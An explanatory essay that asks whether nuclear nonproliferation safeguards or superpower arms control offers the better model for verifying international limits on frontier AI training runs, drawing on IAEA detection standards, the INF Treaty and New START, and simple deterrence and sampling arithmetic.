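# Nuclear Nonproliferation or Superpower Arms Control: Which Comparison Fits the Verification of Frontier AI?

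## Two kinds of nuclear agreement and the question they pose for AI

Verification of frontier AI means checking whether states keep to agreed rules on the most capable AI models. No treaty limits the development of such models yet. Researchers who study how one might work have borrowed heavily from nuclear agreements, because states have decades of practice in checking on each other's nuclear weapons programs. Most of that practice falls into two traditions. Nonproliferation tries to stop states that lack nuclear weapons from getting them. Superpower arms control limited weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) already had. The two traditions differ on how small a violation the checks must catch and how soon, which any AI agreement would also have to settle.

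### Training runs and why states might limit them

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models of its time. Developers make one in a training run, a long computation that passes huge amounts of data through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A run usually takes thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months. The result is a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

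Most proposals for AI limits start with the computing power used in training, or compute, which can be counted in chips or in total operations. They start there because compute is physical. A cluster of chips needs a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and leave little trace. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, reports that training compute has doubled roughly every six months over a decade and that a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

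A rule on compute could cap the size of any run, or it could only require states to declare runs above a certain size. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines the second kind, in which the United States and China would announce in advance every run above a set number of operations and let monitors follow it. An undeclared run above that number would be a breach.

Shared danger is one reason either government might sign. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, name easier access to weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over AI as risks grave enough to make rivals negotiate. Daley offers a more modest motive, which is that two governments that fully intend to go on competing may each still want warning of what the other is building. Daley acknowledges that this bargain fails when a state expects its lead to become permanent, because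 that state has little reason to give anyone warning.

Both motives depend on the other side's compliance. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to restrain themselves if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. A covert training run, hidden from the other parties to the agreement, would put the honest party at that disadvantage. It is also the most worrying violation because inspectors would have nowhere to start. If a developer declares a run and then skips a required safety test, inspectors can still examine a known building, known chips and a set of records. A covert run also leaves little time to respond, because a system provides what Daley calls "information, not a warning" if it discovers the run after the developer has trained and copied the model.

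### The treaty against new nuclear powers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides its members into two classes. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China meet this definition. They may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to make or acquire a nuclear weapon. Almost every state without nuclear weapons joined on these unequal terms and kept to them, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Three states that never joined built nuclear weapons, as did North Korea, which joined but later left.

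Most members are therefore allowed no bombs, but inspectors spend little of their time looking for them. They track uranium and plutonium. Baker explains that getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, while design and assembly are simple by comparison. Civilian nuclear power needs much of the same material and equipment. For example, centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can be rearranged to enrich it for weapons. So the treaty lets members have reactors and in return puts their nuclear material under safeguards, the accounting, inspection and monitoring that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. A state declares what it holds and where. Inspectors then measure the material, take samples, and leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. The treaty requires safeguards only for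 states without nuclear weapons.

The IAEA cannot impose penalties itself. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that inspectors report their findings to a board of 35 member states, which may refer a case to the UN Security Council, and the Council then decides on sanctions or force. Early detection matters so much in nuclear nonproliferation partly because these later steps are slow.

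### American and Soviet limits on what each already had

Superpower arms control had two parties, both with large arsenals and neither willing to accept a lower status. They mostly limited the means of delivery (missiles, bombers, submarine launch tubes) and, in later treaties, the warheads deployed on them. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in 1972, had no inspectors; each side counted the other's launchers from space. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), in force from 1994, extended inspection to the long-range weapons that mattered most.

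Americans and Soviets inspected each other's sites, under quotas and with escorts, and no international agency took part. Baker describes the most intrusive arrangement, at three missile assembly plants, where thirty foreign monitors lived near the site, watched its perimeter and checked every outgoing object large enough to hold a banned missile. Disputes went to a joint commission that could act only by consensus.

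The last treaty in this line, New START, came into force in February 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, as NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026) reported. Verification ended before the limits did. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended participation in February 2023, Wasil and colleagues record, though both governments said they would still respect the limits. In September 2025 Moscow offered to observe the caps for one more year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter this sounded like a good idea, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* he apparently never answered the offer. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without limits for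 the first time in decades. Trump called for a new treaty within hours. That September, AMC Insights (2026), a series from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, still described New START as having no successor in sight.

The same series includes 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Adopting the superpower model for AI would mean reviving an approach that the superpowers themselves have let lapse. By contrast, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely in 1995.

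### How much cheating is too much

Superpower negotiators never claimed they could detect every violation. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's senior adviser on arms control, set out their standard at the National Press Club in Washington on 15 December 1987, a week after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), a declassified file, contains the State Department's text of the speech. Nitze said verification should ensure that the other side has not exceeded the treaty's limits in any "militarily significant way", and that if it has, the United States should be able to "detect such violations in time to respond as necessary". Reagan's administration called this effective verification. A militarily significant violation is one large enough to change the military balance, so the standard allows for the possibility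 that smaller ones might go undetected.

Nitze conceded that nobody could rule out the Soviets hiding an INF missile somewhere on their territory. Only inspections anywhere, at any time and with no right of refusal could offer hope of such a guarantee, and Washington did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same access in America. But he argued that a hidden missile would be of little use, because the Soviets could not test it, train troops to use it or maintain the bases it needed without being noticed. He repeated the argument to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee the next month, saying that a secret force of any military significance would come only at great cost and risk, and would grow less reliable over time (Belcher 1988, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*).

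Senator Jesse Helms was not persuaded, citing classified estimates that the Soviets might have up to 300 more medium-range missiles than the 650 they had declared. Nitze replied that the Soviet figures generally fell within the range of American intelligence estimates. The two men were arguing over hundreds of missiles, and neither treated a single one as the test of the treaty. NATO, after all, would keep some 4,000 nuclear warheads in Europe even with the INF missiles gone. American officials later defended New START on similar grounds, arguing that the United States would retain spare warheads that it could load back onto its missiles if Russia cheated.

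A 1980s study from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, tied this tolerance to a military doctrine. American governments of the 1960s and 1970s had asked only for "adequate" verification because they held that, when both sides already had large arsenals, small changes in the balance made no military difference. The Reagan administration preferred "effective" verification, and under its doctrine a marginal lead did have value. Yet the change from "adequate" to "effective" mattered less than the size of the arsenals. After almost forty years of arms control, the study concluded, the only workable standard was the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond, which is very nearly what Nitze said.

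IAEA safeguards aim to detect something far smaller. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements, gives their objective as the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, each about enough for one bomb.

Both standards are judgements, not scientific findings. Daley recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Inspections had real value because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each government's number was its own judgement of how much doubt it would accept. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty that followed that year did not cover underground tests.

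### What AI researchers have taken from both

Baker's 2023 study was the first to look closely at nuclear verification as a guide for AI treaties, as far as Baker could find. It covers nonproliferation and superpower arms control, and adds a third group, the bans on nuclear testing, which states monitor mainly from a distance with sensors that pick up acoustic waves and airborne particles. The strongest system in each group had no known major failure. Weaker predecessors did fail, above all the early safeguards, which concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The strongest systems' good record deserves some caution, because it rests on a handful of known attempts at serious cheating and would not include any that went undetected.

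Baker argues that if states first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and start with a limited system that they can later tighten, the main difficulties of verifying AI agreements become comparable to those nuclear negotiators have managed before. Every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. Baker also expects governments to accept less cost and intrusion for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, at least while AI security is a low priority for them.

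Baker treats the traditions together, which can make them look more alike than they are. Baker describes nuclear verification at its best as aiming to detect any attempted violation quickly, with a probability high enough to deter it. That is close to the aim of safeguards, and more than Nitze asked for.

Later work mixes the two traditions. Baker and colleagues (2025) divide the task into checking declared uses of compute and ruling out undeclared ones, a division familiar from safeguards. But some of their tools are closer to START, such as monitoring devices that both sides have vetted, much as American and Soviet officials examined each other's inspection equipment. They set out six largely independent layers of checks, from security features inside the chips to whistleblowers and national intelligence, and warn that states could probably get round the technical layers until research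 is well beyond its present stage. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) measures how intensive verification has been under different arms control agreements, with AI in mind.

Others doubt that the nuclear comparison carries over. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that the real contest is over inputs such as chips, factories and talent. This objection applies more to the superpower model, which counted finished weapons, than to safeguards, which follow an input through a civilian industry. Daley accepts the nuclear precedents as a source of method but not as a guide to strategy. Some superpower agreements depended partly on parity and on each side's acceptance that the other could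 destroy it, and these conditions may not exist in a race for a lasting AI monopoly.

Daley's doubt also applies to Nitze's standard. It was safe to miss a few hidden missiles because a few more changed little between two states that already had thousands. If a single covert training run could matter as much as a state's first bomb, missing even one could be dangerous. Should a limit on AI training meet the standard for a rival's extra missiles or the standard for a single bomb's worth of plutonium?

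## Why a first bomb matters more than one more warhead

The case for the single-bomb standard starts from the claim that a covert training run would give a state something its neighbours lack altogether, as a first bomb does.

### The argument in steps

Suppose several states agree to cap the compute in any training run, and one of them secretly trains a model far above the cap. The argument then goes:

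1. The covert run gives the cheating state a lead, because its model is more capable than any the others may lawfully train.
2. The other states have obeyed the cap, so they have nothing to offset that lead.
3. The lead lasts long enough to become a decisive advantage, which lets its holder prevail and which the others cannot undo in time.
4. One missed violation can therefore be ruinous, as a neighbour's secret first bomb can be and as one more warhead among thousands is not.

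If all of this holds, inspectors should aim to catch a single run while there is still time to act, much as nuclear safeguards are designed to catch the material for a single bomb.

A state that cheats gains the largest lead when an agreement caps capability. The rule Daley examines only requires states to declare their large training runs, so everyone keeps training openly. Under that rule, a cheater's lead is at most the gap between its hidden model and the best declared one, which is closer to an extra warhead than to a first bomb. The comparison with a first bomb therefore applies mainly to agreements that keep every party below some level of capability.

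Researchers have argued for parts of this chain more often than for the whole. Daley comes close to claiming that the lead lasts, but presents this only as a possibility and does not conclude that monitoring should therefore be stricter. Daley also calls the analogy between AI and arms control "methodological, not strategic", whereas the first-bomb argument is a strategic analogy. Daley's doubt about parity does not apply to the first-bomb argument, which does not assume parity, but Daley does not endorse the argument.

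Others set very strict standards without mentioning bombs. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, count the search for hidden computing capacity as successful only if no facility above the agreed compute threshold remains unknown, because undetected chips that together exceed the threshold can break the agreement on their own. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, want verification and enforcement to make violations several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long. They want this much because the likely violators are states with ample resources, but they think weaker measures can still help in combination.

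The most dramatic account of the advantage comes from debates about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, considers a possible "wonder weapon" that could override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. It cites a report that compared a state with the only superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The essay itself concludes, much more cautiously, that decisive leads may be short-lived and hard to recognise at the time.

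Baker explains why weak verification would be dangerous even before anyone cheated. It deters cheating less and makes other states less likely to stop a state that cheats. It also gives each state a reason to cheat first, for fear that the others soon will. Baker assumes here that governments can tell when verification is weak, and that they face either something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cheating whatever the other does, or a situation in which each would comply if it trusted the other. The more a state could gain by cheating, the more tempted it would be to cheat first.

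### Ten hidden warheads in a large arsenal and in none

Ten hidden warheads would have added about 0.6% to New START's limit of 1,550. The same ten matter more as the legal limit falls.

| Legal limit for each side | Cheater's total with ten hidden warheads | Cheater's margin over an honest rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1,550 | 1,560 | 0.6% |
| 500 | 510 | 2% |
| 100 | 110 | 10% |
| 10 | 20 | 100% |
| 0 | 10 | Monopoly |

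Nitze's test of a militarily significant violation comes from the top of this table. *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (Perkovich and Acton, 2008) reports that for the SS-20, a Soviet missile banned by the INF Treaty, the threshold of significance was about 50 missiles. The most common version carried three warheads, so the Soviet Union could have kept up to 150 banned warheads without crossing the threshold. The United States could accept this partly because it kept an assured ability to retaliate. Perkovich and Acton think that if both sides had had fewer other weapons, the United States would probably have needed to look harder for SS-20s.

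Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, drew the general lesson in 1961 that as states approach zero weapons, fewer hidden ones are enough to matter, so inspection has to increase. Strategists call the graph of this relationship the Wiesner curve. It implies that the last step, from a few weapons to none, is the hardest to verify.

Perkovich and Acton doubt that inspection must keep getting stricter until states reach zero warheads. The physicist Allan Krass pointed out that Wiesner assumed distrust stays constant while states disarm. Years of clean inspections might reduce it. The INF Treaty had no end date but its inspections did, which suggests that both governments expected to need less reassurance over time. Steve Fetter, a specialist in arms control verification, has suggested that inspection might need to be strictest at around 100 warheads, after which a good record could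 give states enough confidence to disarm completely.

Fetter (1996) notes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that ten years without evidence of cheating might raise confidence a great deal while doing little to raise the chance of finding a hidden stockpile. A dozen bombs would fit in any warehouse or basement, and a small trained team could look after them. Inspectors would probably never find them unless someone who knew about them talked. Fetter concludes that no conceivable inspection system could rule out a dozen "bombs in the basement", or even a hundred, in a state that once had a large arsenal.

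The records of states with large arsenals leave plenty of room for concealment. The United States made slightly more than 100 tons of plutonium for weapons, and its accounts and physical stock differ by 2.8 tons. In *Verifying Deep Reductions In Nuclear Forces* (1999), Fetter attributes most or all of the gap to measurement errors, since the reactors probably made less than the records show and more plutonium lies in pipes and waste. Still, 2.8 tons would make several hundred bombs. A discrepancy of that size hardly affects the balance while both sides have thousands of warheads, but in a disarmed world it could conceal the largest arsenal on earth. For deep cuts, Fetter recommends designing the remaining forces so that they would still deter an attack even if some cheating went undetected.

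In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Thomas Schelling (2009), one of the founders of nuclear strategy, observed that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. He expected every former nuclear power to keep plans for rapid rearmament, so any crisis could set off a race in which "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt." The winner might use its small monopoly to bomb its rival's laboratories and reactors before they could produce anything, or demand under threat that the rival admit inspectors to dismantle them.

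Fetter and Oelrich disagree in *Verifying a Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons* (2010). They argue that a cheating state with one or a few bombs could make little more than empty threats. It would need dozens to deter reprisals, stop other states from rebuilding their arsenals, and allow for duds and losses. They estimate that a militarily significant violation would take between several dozen and 100 deliverable weapons, even if no other state had any.

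Fetter and Oelrich also looked at how much nuclear weapons have helped states against opponents without them. A database of international crises lists 51 since 1945 in which only one side had nuclear weapons and at least one side was unhappy with the outcome. The nuclear-armed side got its way in about three-quarters of them, but they attribute all of these successes except the Berlin crisis of 1948 to its stronger conventional forces. Nuclear powers also lost to weaker opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Fetter and Oelrich admit that this evidence leaves out any crisis that nuclear weapons prevented from starting, and that a state that broke a global ban would face a very different world.

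Despite their disagreements, these authors treat the value of a hidden bomb as depending on what others have or could soon build. Fetter and Oelrich estimate that a violator would have perhaps six months to two years before other states rebuilt their arsenals. Fetter's earlier estimates explain why this period might be so short. An industrial country with no nuclear facilities might need one to two years to produce material for a few bombs, but one with a working reprocessing or enrichment plant might need only a month or two. A state could be ready even sooner if it kept bomb components in monitored storage, to be assembled if another state began assembling its own.

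Similar reasoning applies to AI. States that obey a cap on training but keep their chips could begin a large run of their own as soon as they learned of a breach, and a run takes weeks or months. They might catch up quickly. Whether they would depends partly on what the cheating state does with its model in the meantime, since it could use the model to speed up its own AI research and so widen the gap. (Whether AI has any threshold as sharp as a first bomb is a separate dispute.)

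They would also have to learn of the breach, which may be harder with AI. Fetter and Oelrich point out that a state cannot threaten anyone with a secret bomb without revealing it, and that revealing it brings on sanctions, military action and rearmament. The owner of a secret AI model could use it to look for flaws in a rival's software or design better weapons without revealing that the model exists.

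Keeping spare chips as insurance has a drawback that Fetter identified for nuclear weapons. If states may keep the means to rearm, their lawful activity hides unlawful activity, and in a crisis each may rush to act first. Idle chips would pose the same problem, because a dishonest state could use them to get ahead instead of to catch up.

### How likely detection must be

A simple calculation shows how the size of the prize affects the standard of verification. Let p be the probability that other states detect a covert run in time to deny the cheater its benefit. Let G be the cheater's gain if they miss it, and L its loss if they catch it, both measured against the result of complying. On average a state that cheats can expect:

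(1 − p) × G − p × L

Cheating pays if this comes to more than zero, which happens when G is greater than p × (G + L). So cheating pays unless:

p > G / (G + L)

Suppose the loss is 10. If the gain is 1, as it might be for an extra warhead, a detection chance of about 9% is enough to make cheating a bad bet. If the gain is 100, as it might be for a monopoly, the chance must be about 91%. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show that the same penalty can require very different inspection systems. Only the ratio of gain to loss matters, so the units make no difference.

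The formula holds only if detection comes early enough to cancel the gain. If it comes too late, the cheater keeps the gain and suffers only the penalty, and the condition becomes p > G / L.

| Gain (G), with a loss (L) of 10 | Detection needed if it cancels the gain | Detection needed if it comes too late to do so |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 5 | 33% | 50% |
| 100 | 91% | No probability is high enough |

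Late detection deters small violations almost as well as early detection does, but it does not deter a violation large enough to bring a monopoly, because the monopoly would be worth having even if punishment were certain. This is a stronger reason to detect violations quickly than the need to give diplomats time to work. An AI agreement that reliably exposed covert training runs a year after they finished might be adequate if a run brought little advantage, but useless if it brought a great deal.

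Heavier penalties can make up for weaker detection. With a gain of 100, raising the loss from 10 to 100 lowers the required probability of detection from 91% to 50%, and raising it to 1,000 brings the probability back to 9%. Acton (2011) argues in *Verification Challenges* that an imperfect system for verifying nuclear disarmament may likewise deter well enough if the response to violations is "swift, certain and effective", but adds that responses at the time could hardly be described that way. Fetter would get a similar effect from promises by the great powers to defend one another and punish violators together, so long as everyone believed the promises.

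Scher and Thiergart's proposal relies on the cost of cheating, which a state bears whether or not it is caught. If hiding a run cost 50 in the same units, the required probability of detection would fall from 91% to 45%. The cost could be delay as well as money, since a model that arrives years late may no longer be ahead of its rivals.

A state that wins a decisive advantage may also become very hard to punish, which the formula leaves out because it treats gain and loss as independent. That is why Fetter and Oelrich's violator wants dozens of bombs, including some to use against the airbases and aircraft carriers from which a reprisal would come. As the gain grows, the loss others can impose may shrink, and both changes raise the probability of detection that the agreement needs.

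The formula also leaves out fear. It measures the gain from cheating against peaceful compliance, but a government that suspects its rival of cheating will measure it against falling behind, which makes the gain look larger. The formula also describes only the cheater's decision. A 91% chance of detection may persuade most governments not to cheat, but if one cheated anyway, there would still be a 9% chance that nobody noticed. Negotiators could accept that risk for an extra missile but might well reject it for something they believed to be ruinous.

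### Whether nuclear weapons offset an AI lead

A state without nuclear weapons cannot respond in kind to a neighbour's first bomb. But the United States and China, the most likely parties to an AI agreement, both have nuclear weapons, which might offset even a large lead in AI by the other side.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made this case in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours about second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Lalwani said an attacker could remove that ability by destroying all of a rival's weapons at once, disabling the networks that carry its launch orders, or building missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived. Winter-Levy argued that if AI cannot do any of these, even a state with a large lead must hold back on whatever its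 rival cares about most.

They think all three are very hard. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be enough to make an attack suicidal. Defenders have cheap countermeasures that don't require advanced AI, such as decoys, netting over roads and faster trucks for mobile launchers. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter that may contain the prime minister's instructions in case the government no longer exists. Nobody can rehearse the whole attack, so a president would have to trust a system that had never faced a real test.

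Winter-Levy added the precedent that the United States had the bomb before the Soviet Union and did not exploit its advantage. American leaders doubted that the public would tolerate a preemptive strike, and they did not want the country to look like the aggressor in a new war. This precedent is strong because it concerns an actual first bomb, but it covers only one government over about four years. That government had also just used the bomb on Japan, which could not retaliate with one of its own.

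Unlike a new AI model, the first Soviet test, which ended the monopoly, left radioactive traces in the air that others could detect. The Modern War Institute essay recounts how American and British aircraft collected these traces on paper filters, and how some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe that the Soviets had tested a bomb.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in reply that disarming a nuclear rival has always been possible in principle but too expensive to attempt. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender goes bankrupt first. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of designing and building military hardware by a factor of ten. If only one side had that AI, its interceptors might cost $100,000 while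 the other side's missiles still cost $1 million, and building many interceptors would make sense.

Pimpale then describes what the leader could afford. Radar satellites would look for the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface, lasers would search the upper 200 metres of water, and underwater drones would follow whatever they found. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would intercept missiles that survived the first strike. More accurate weapons could have much smaller yields, which might reduce the deaths from an attack from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo against launching one. The lagging state could build more missiles, but each would cost more to build than the leader would pay to defeat it.

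The forecast depends on AI doing most of the intellectual work in aerospace, and on that work making up a large share of spending. Pimpale's evidence is the accounts of two launch companies, where research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending and administration takes about another fifth. The accounts show that there is a lot to save, but not that savings on office work would carry over to thousands of satellites, which still have to be built and launched.

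Winter-Levy and Lalwani do not rule out a dangerous gap. They think the outcome depends on whether AI advances faster than threatened states can adapt. If one country's systems went from well below human ability to well above it within weeks or months, that "could really change the calculus", Lalwani said. They are least sure about cyberattacks on command networks. Winter-Levy also described a debate among strategists over partial success. Many academics think destroying 90% of Russian or Chinese weapons would be pointless because the remaining 10% would still be devastating, but American policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

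The two accounts agree more than they seem to about what would make a covert run dangerous. The satellites and interceptors Pimpale describes would take years to build, in full view, and Winter-Levy thinks other states would notice such projects and have time to respond. If the lead could do serious harm only after large and visible construction, missing the run would not be fatal, because rivals would get a later warning. But Winter-Levy also suggests that a sudden improvement in how one state analyses the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects might locate a rival's mobile launchers without any outward change. Rivals would then have nothing to detect after the run.

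A state might act on the fear alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), reporting on a February 2026 roundtable, raises the possibility that AI could erode some countries' ability to retaliate and push them to use their weapons before they lose them. Pimpale likewise expects governments to enlarge their arsenals and shorten their decision times before any disarming strike is possible. A suspected covert training run could therefore raise the risk of war even if the model turned out unremarkable.

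If nuclear retaliation does survive, though, it would limit what a cheater could gain, which favours the more relaxed superpower standard. But the cheater's own nuclear weapons would also limit how severely others could punish it. Winter-Levy's example is North Korea, which the United States and South Korea struggle to coerce although their combined economies are about a thousand times larger. In the illustrative figures, cutting the gain from 100 to 20 lowers the required probability of detection from 91% to 67%. If the loss also falls, from 10 to 2, because nobody dares to impose more, the requirement returns to 91%.

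## How nuclear safeguards decide what they must detect

A requirement to catch cheating 91% of the time means little until somebody decides how large a violation inspectors must catch and how soon. The IAEA has had to settle both points for nuclear material. Paragraph 28 of its 1972 model agreement provides for timely detection of significant quantities but gives no figure for either. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, trace the figures to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of experts that advises the agency. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), a reference book with no legal force, lists the current amounts.

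Inspectors do not have to show that missing material went into a bomb. Paragraph 28 also covers diversion "for purposes unknown", and Carlson and colleagues explain that without these words the IAEA would bear a burden of proof it could probably never meet.

### One bomb's worth of material

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material with which it cannot rule out a state making a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg. The figure allows for material lost in conversion and manufacture, so a bomb made from 8 kg would contain somewhat less. The IAEA also warns against confusing a significant quantity with a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

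Uranium is more complicated because weapons depend on one isotope, uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Enrichment plants raise that share. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as highly enriched, and its significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235. For low enriched uranium, which fuels most power reactors, the significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235, or almost 1.9 tonnes of uranium at a typical enrichment of 4%. This threshold is higher because a state would have to enrich the material further, and some uranium-235 always stays behind in the waste. For natural uranium, the significant quantity is 10 tonnes, which contains about 70 kg of uranium-235.

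At the end of 2018 the IAEA had 212,814 significant quantities of nuclear material under safeguards in 182 states, according to Carlson and colleagues. Inspectors check plant by plant for the loss of a single significant quantity.

### How long a state would need

The time limits are based on conversion time, the estimated time a state would need to turn diverted material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA assumes the state has already built every facility it needs, rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and made and tested all the non-nuclear parts. The estimate leaves out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon.

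The IAEA's 2001 edition of the glossary turned these estimates into timeliness goals, which determine how often inspectors visit.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | 1 month |
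| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The 2001 edition says that detection time should correspond roughly to conversion time. The two do correspond for spent fuel and low enriched uranium, if one takes the slow end of the range, but not for separated plutonium. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have its bomb parts ready almost three weeks before the inspectors came back. The one-month goal gives warning in that case only if the state is less prepared than the IAEA assumes, or if a camera or a broken seal reveals the diversion sooner.

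The goals deal with abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a whole significant quantity at once. A state could also take a little at a time, which is called protracted diversion. If it removed 700 g of plutonium a month, it would have its 8 kg within the year, and inspectors would find little missing at any one monthly visit. They look for protracted diversion when the operator closes the accounts and takes a full inventory, usually once a year.

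### The probability the IAEA aims for

Baker gives the IAEA's detection probability for the most sensitive material as 90% in one passage and 90–95% in another. The IAEA's glossaries support 90%. The 2001 edition lists two levels, 90% ("high") and 20% ("low"), and the 2022 edition adds a medium level of 50%. The glossaries do not assign a level to each material. Baker applies the highest level to the most sensitive material at declared sites, while the 2022 edition's example of a check on fresh reactor fuel uses 50%.

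The deterrence formula from the discussion of first bombs gives a sense of how well these detection levels deter cheating. If detection comes in time to cancel the gain, a 90% chance of detection makes cheating a bad bet for any state whose gain would be less than nine times its loss. At 50%, cheating is a bad bet only if the gain is smaller than the loss, and at 20%, only if it is smaller than a quarter of the loss. The IAEA did not derive its levels this way, and it calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

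Inspectors also have to limit false alarms, which occur when the statistics point to missing material but nobody has taken any. The 2001 edition sets the false-alarm rate at 5% or less, and the 2022 edition gives 1% as an example. Neither sets different rates for different materials. The rate has to be low because inspectors must investigate every alarm. But lowering it means that inspectors must ignore larger discrepancies, some of which may be real thefts.

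### From a probability to a number of checks

Inspectors rarely measure everything in a store. Suppose one holds 1,000 containers with 1 kg of plutonium in each. To obtain a significant quantity by emptying containers, a state must empty eight of them and leave convincing dummies. Inspectors choose containers at random, and they succeed if at least one of their choices is a dummy. The IAEA calculates the number of checks as:

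n = N × (1 − (1 − p)^(1/d))

Here N is the number of containers, p is the detection probability inspectors want, and d is the smallest number of containers the state would have to falsify. Inspectors round the result up.

The formula follows from the chance of missing every dummy. If inspectors check a quarter of the containers, each dummy has a 75% chance of escaping inspection. The chance that all eight escape is about 0.75 to the eighth power, or 10%, so the inspectors have about a 90% chance of finding at least one.

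| Detection probability | Containers to check out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 28 |
| 50% | 83 |
| 90% | 251 |
| 95% | 313 |
| 99% | 438 |
| 100% | 993 |

Raising the probability of detection from 50% to 90% triples the number of checks. The number also grows with the size of the store. With 10,000 containers and the same eight dummies, 90% detection takes about 2,500 checks. A country with a larger nuclear industry therefore takes more work to inspect to the same standard, because it has more lawful material to check while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same.

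The state could also take 100 g from each of 80 containers instead of emptying eight. Inspectors would then need to check only 29 containers to have a 90% chance of picking at least one that had been tampered with, but their instruments would have to be precise enough to detect that a tenth of the contents was missing. According to Baker, the IAEA covers both possibilities by making quick, rough measurements of many containers and precise measurements of a smaller random sample.

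The formula works only if an inspector who measures a falsified container always recognises it. If the instrument misses one in five falsified containers, 251 checks give a detection probability of about 83% instead of 90%. The IAEA acknowledges that, for this reason, the probability it achieves may fall short of the level it selected. Sampling can also fail if a state borrows material from another plant to fill the gap while inspectors are present. To counter this, the IAEA inspects both plants at the same time, or at random and at short notice.

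### Plants too large for their own accounts

Random checks suit material that comes in countable units, such as fuel assemblies. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel and extracts the plutonium from it, so much of its stock is liquid in tanks and pipes. The operator can only estimate how much is there. Inspectors then compare the estimate with the books:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

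At a plant that handles only countable items, the material balance should be zero. At a plant that handles liquids or powders it seldom is, because every term in the balance has a measurement error. The IAEA lists the error it expects in the balance at each type of plant, based on operating experience up to the 1970s. It is 0.2% of the material for uranium enrichment and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. These percentages are the same for plants of any size, so larger plants have larger errors in kilograms, while a significant quantity of plutonium remains 8 kg.

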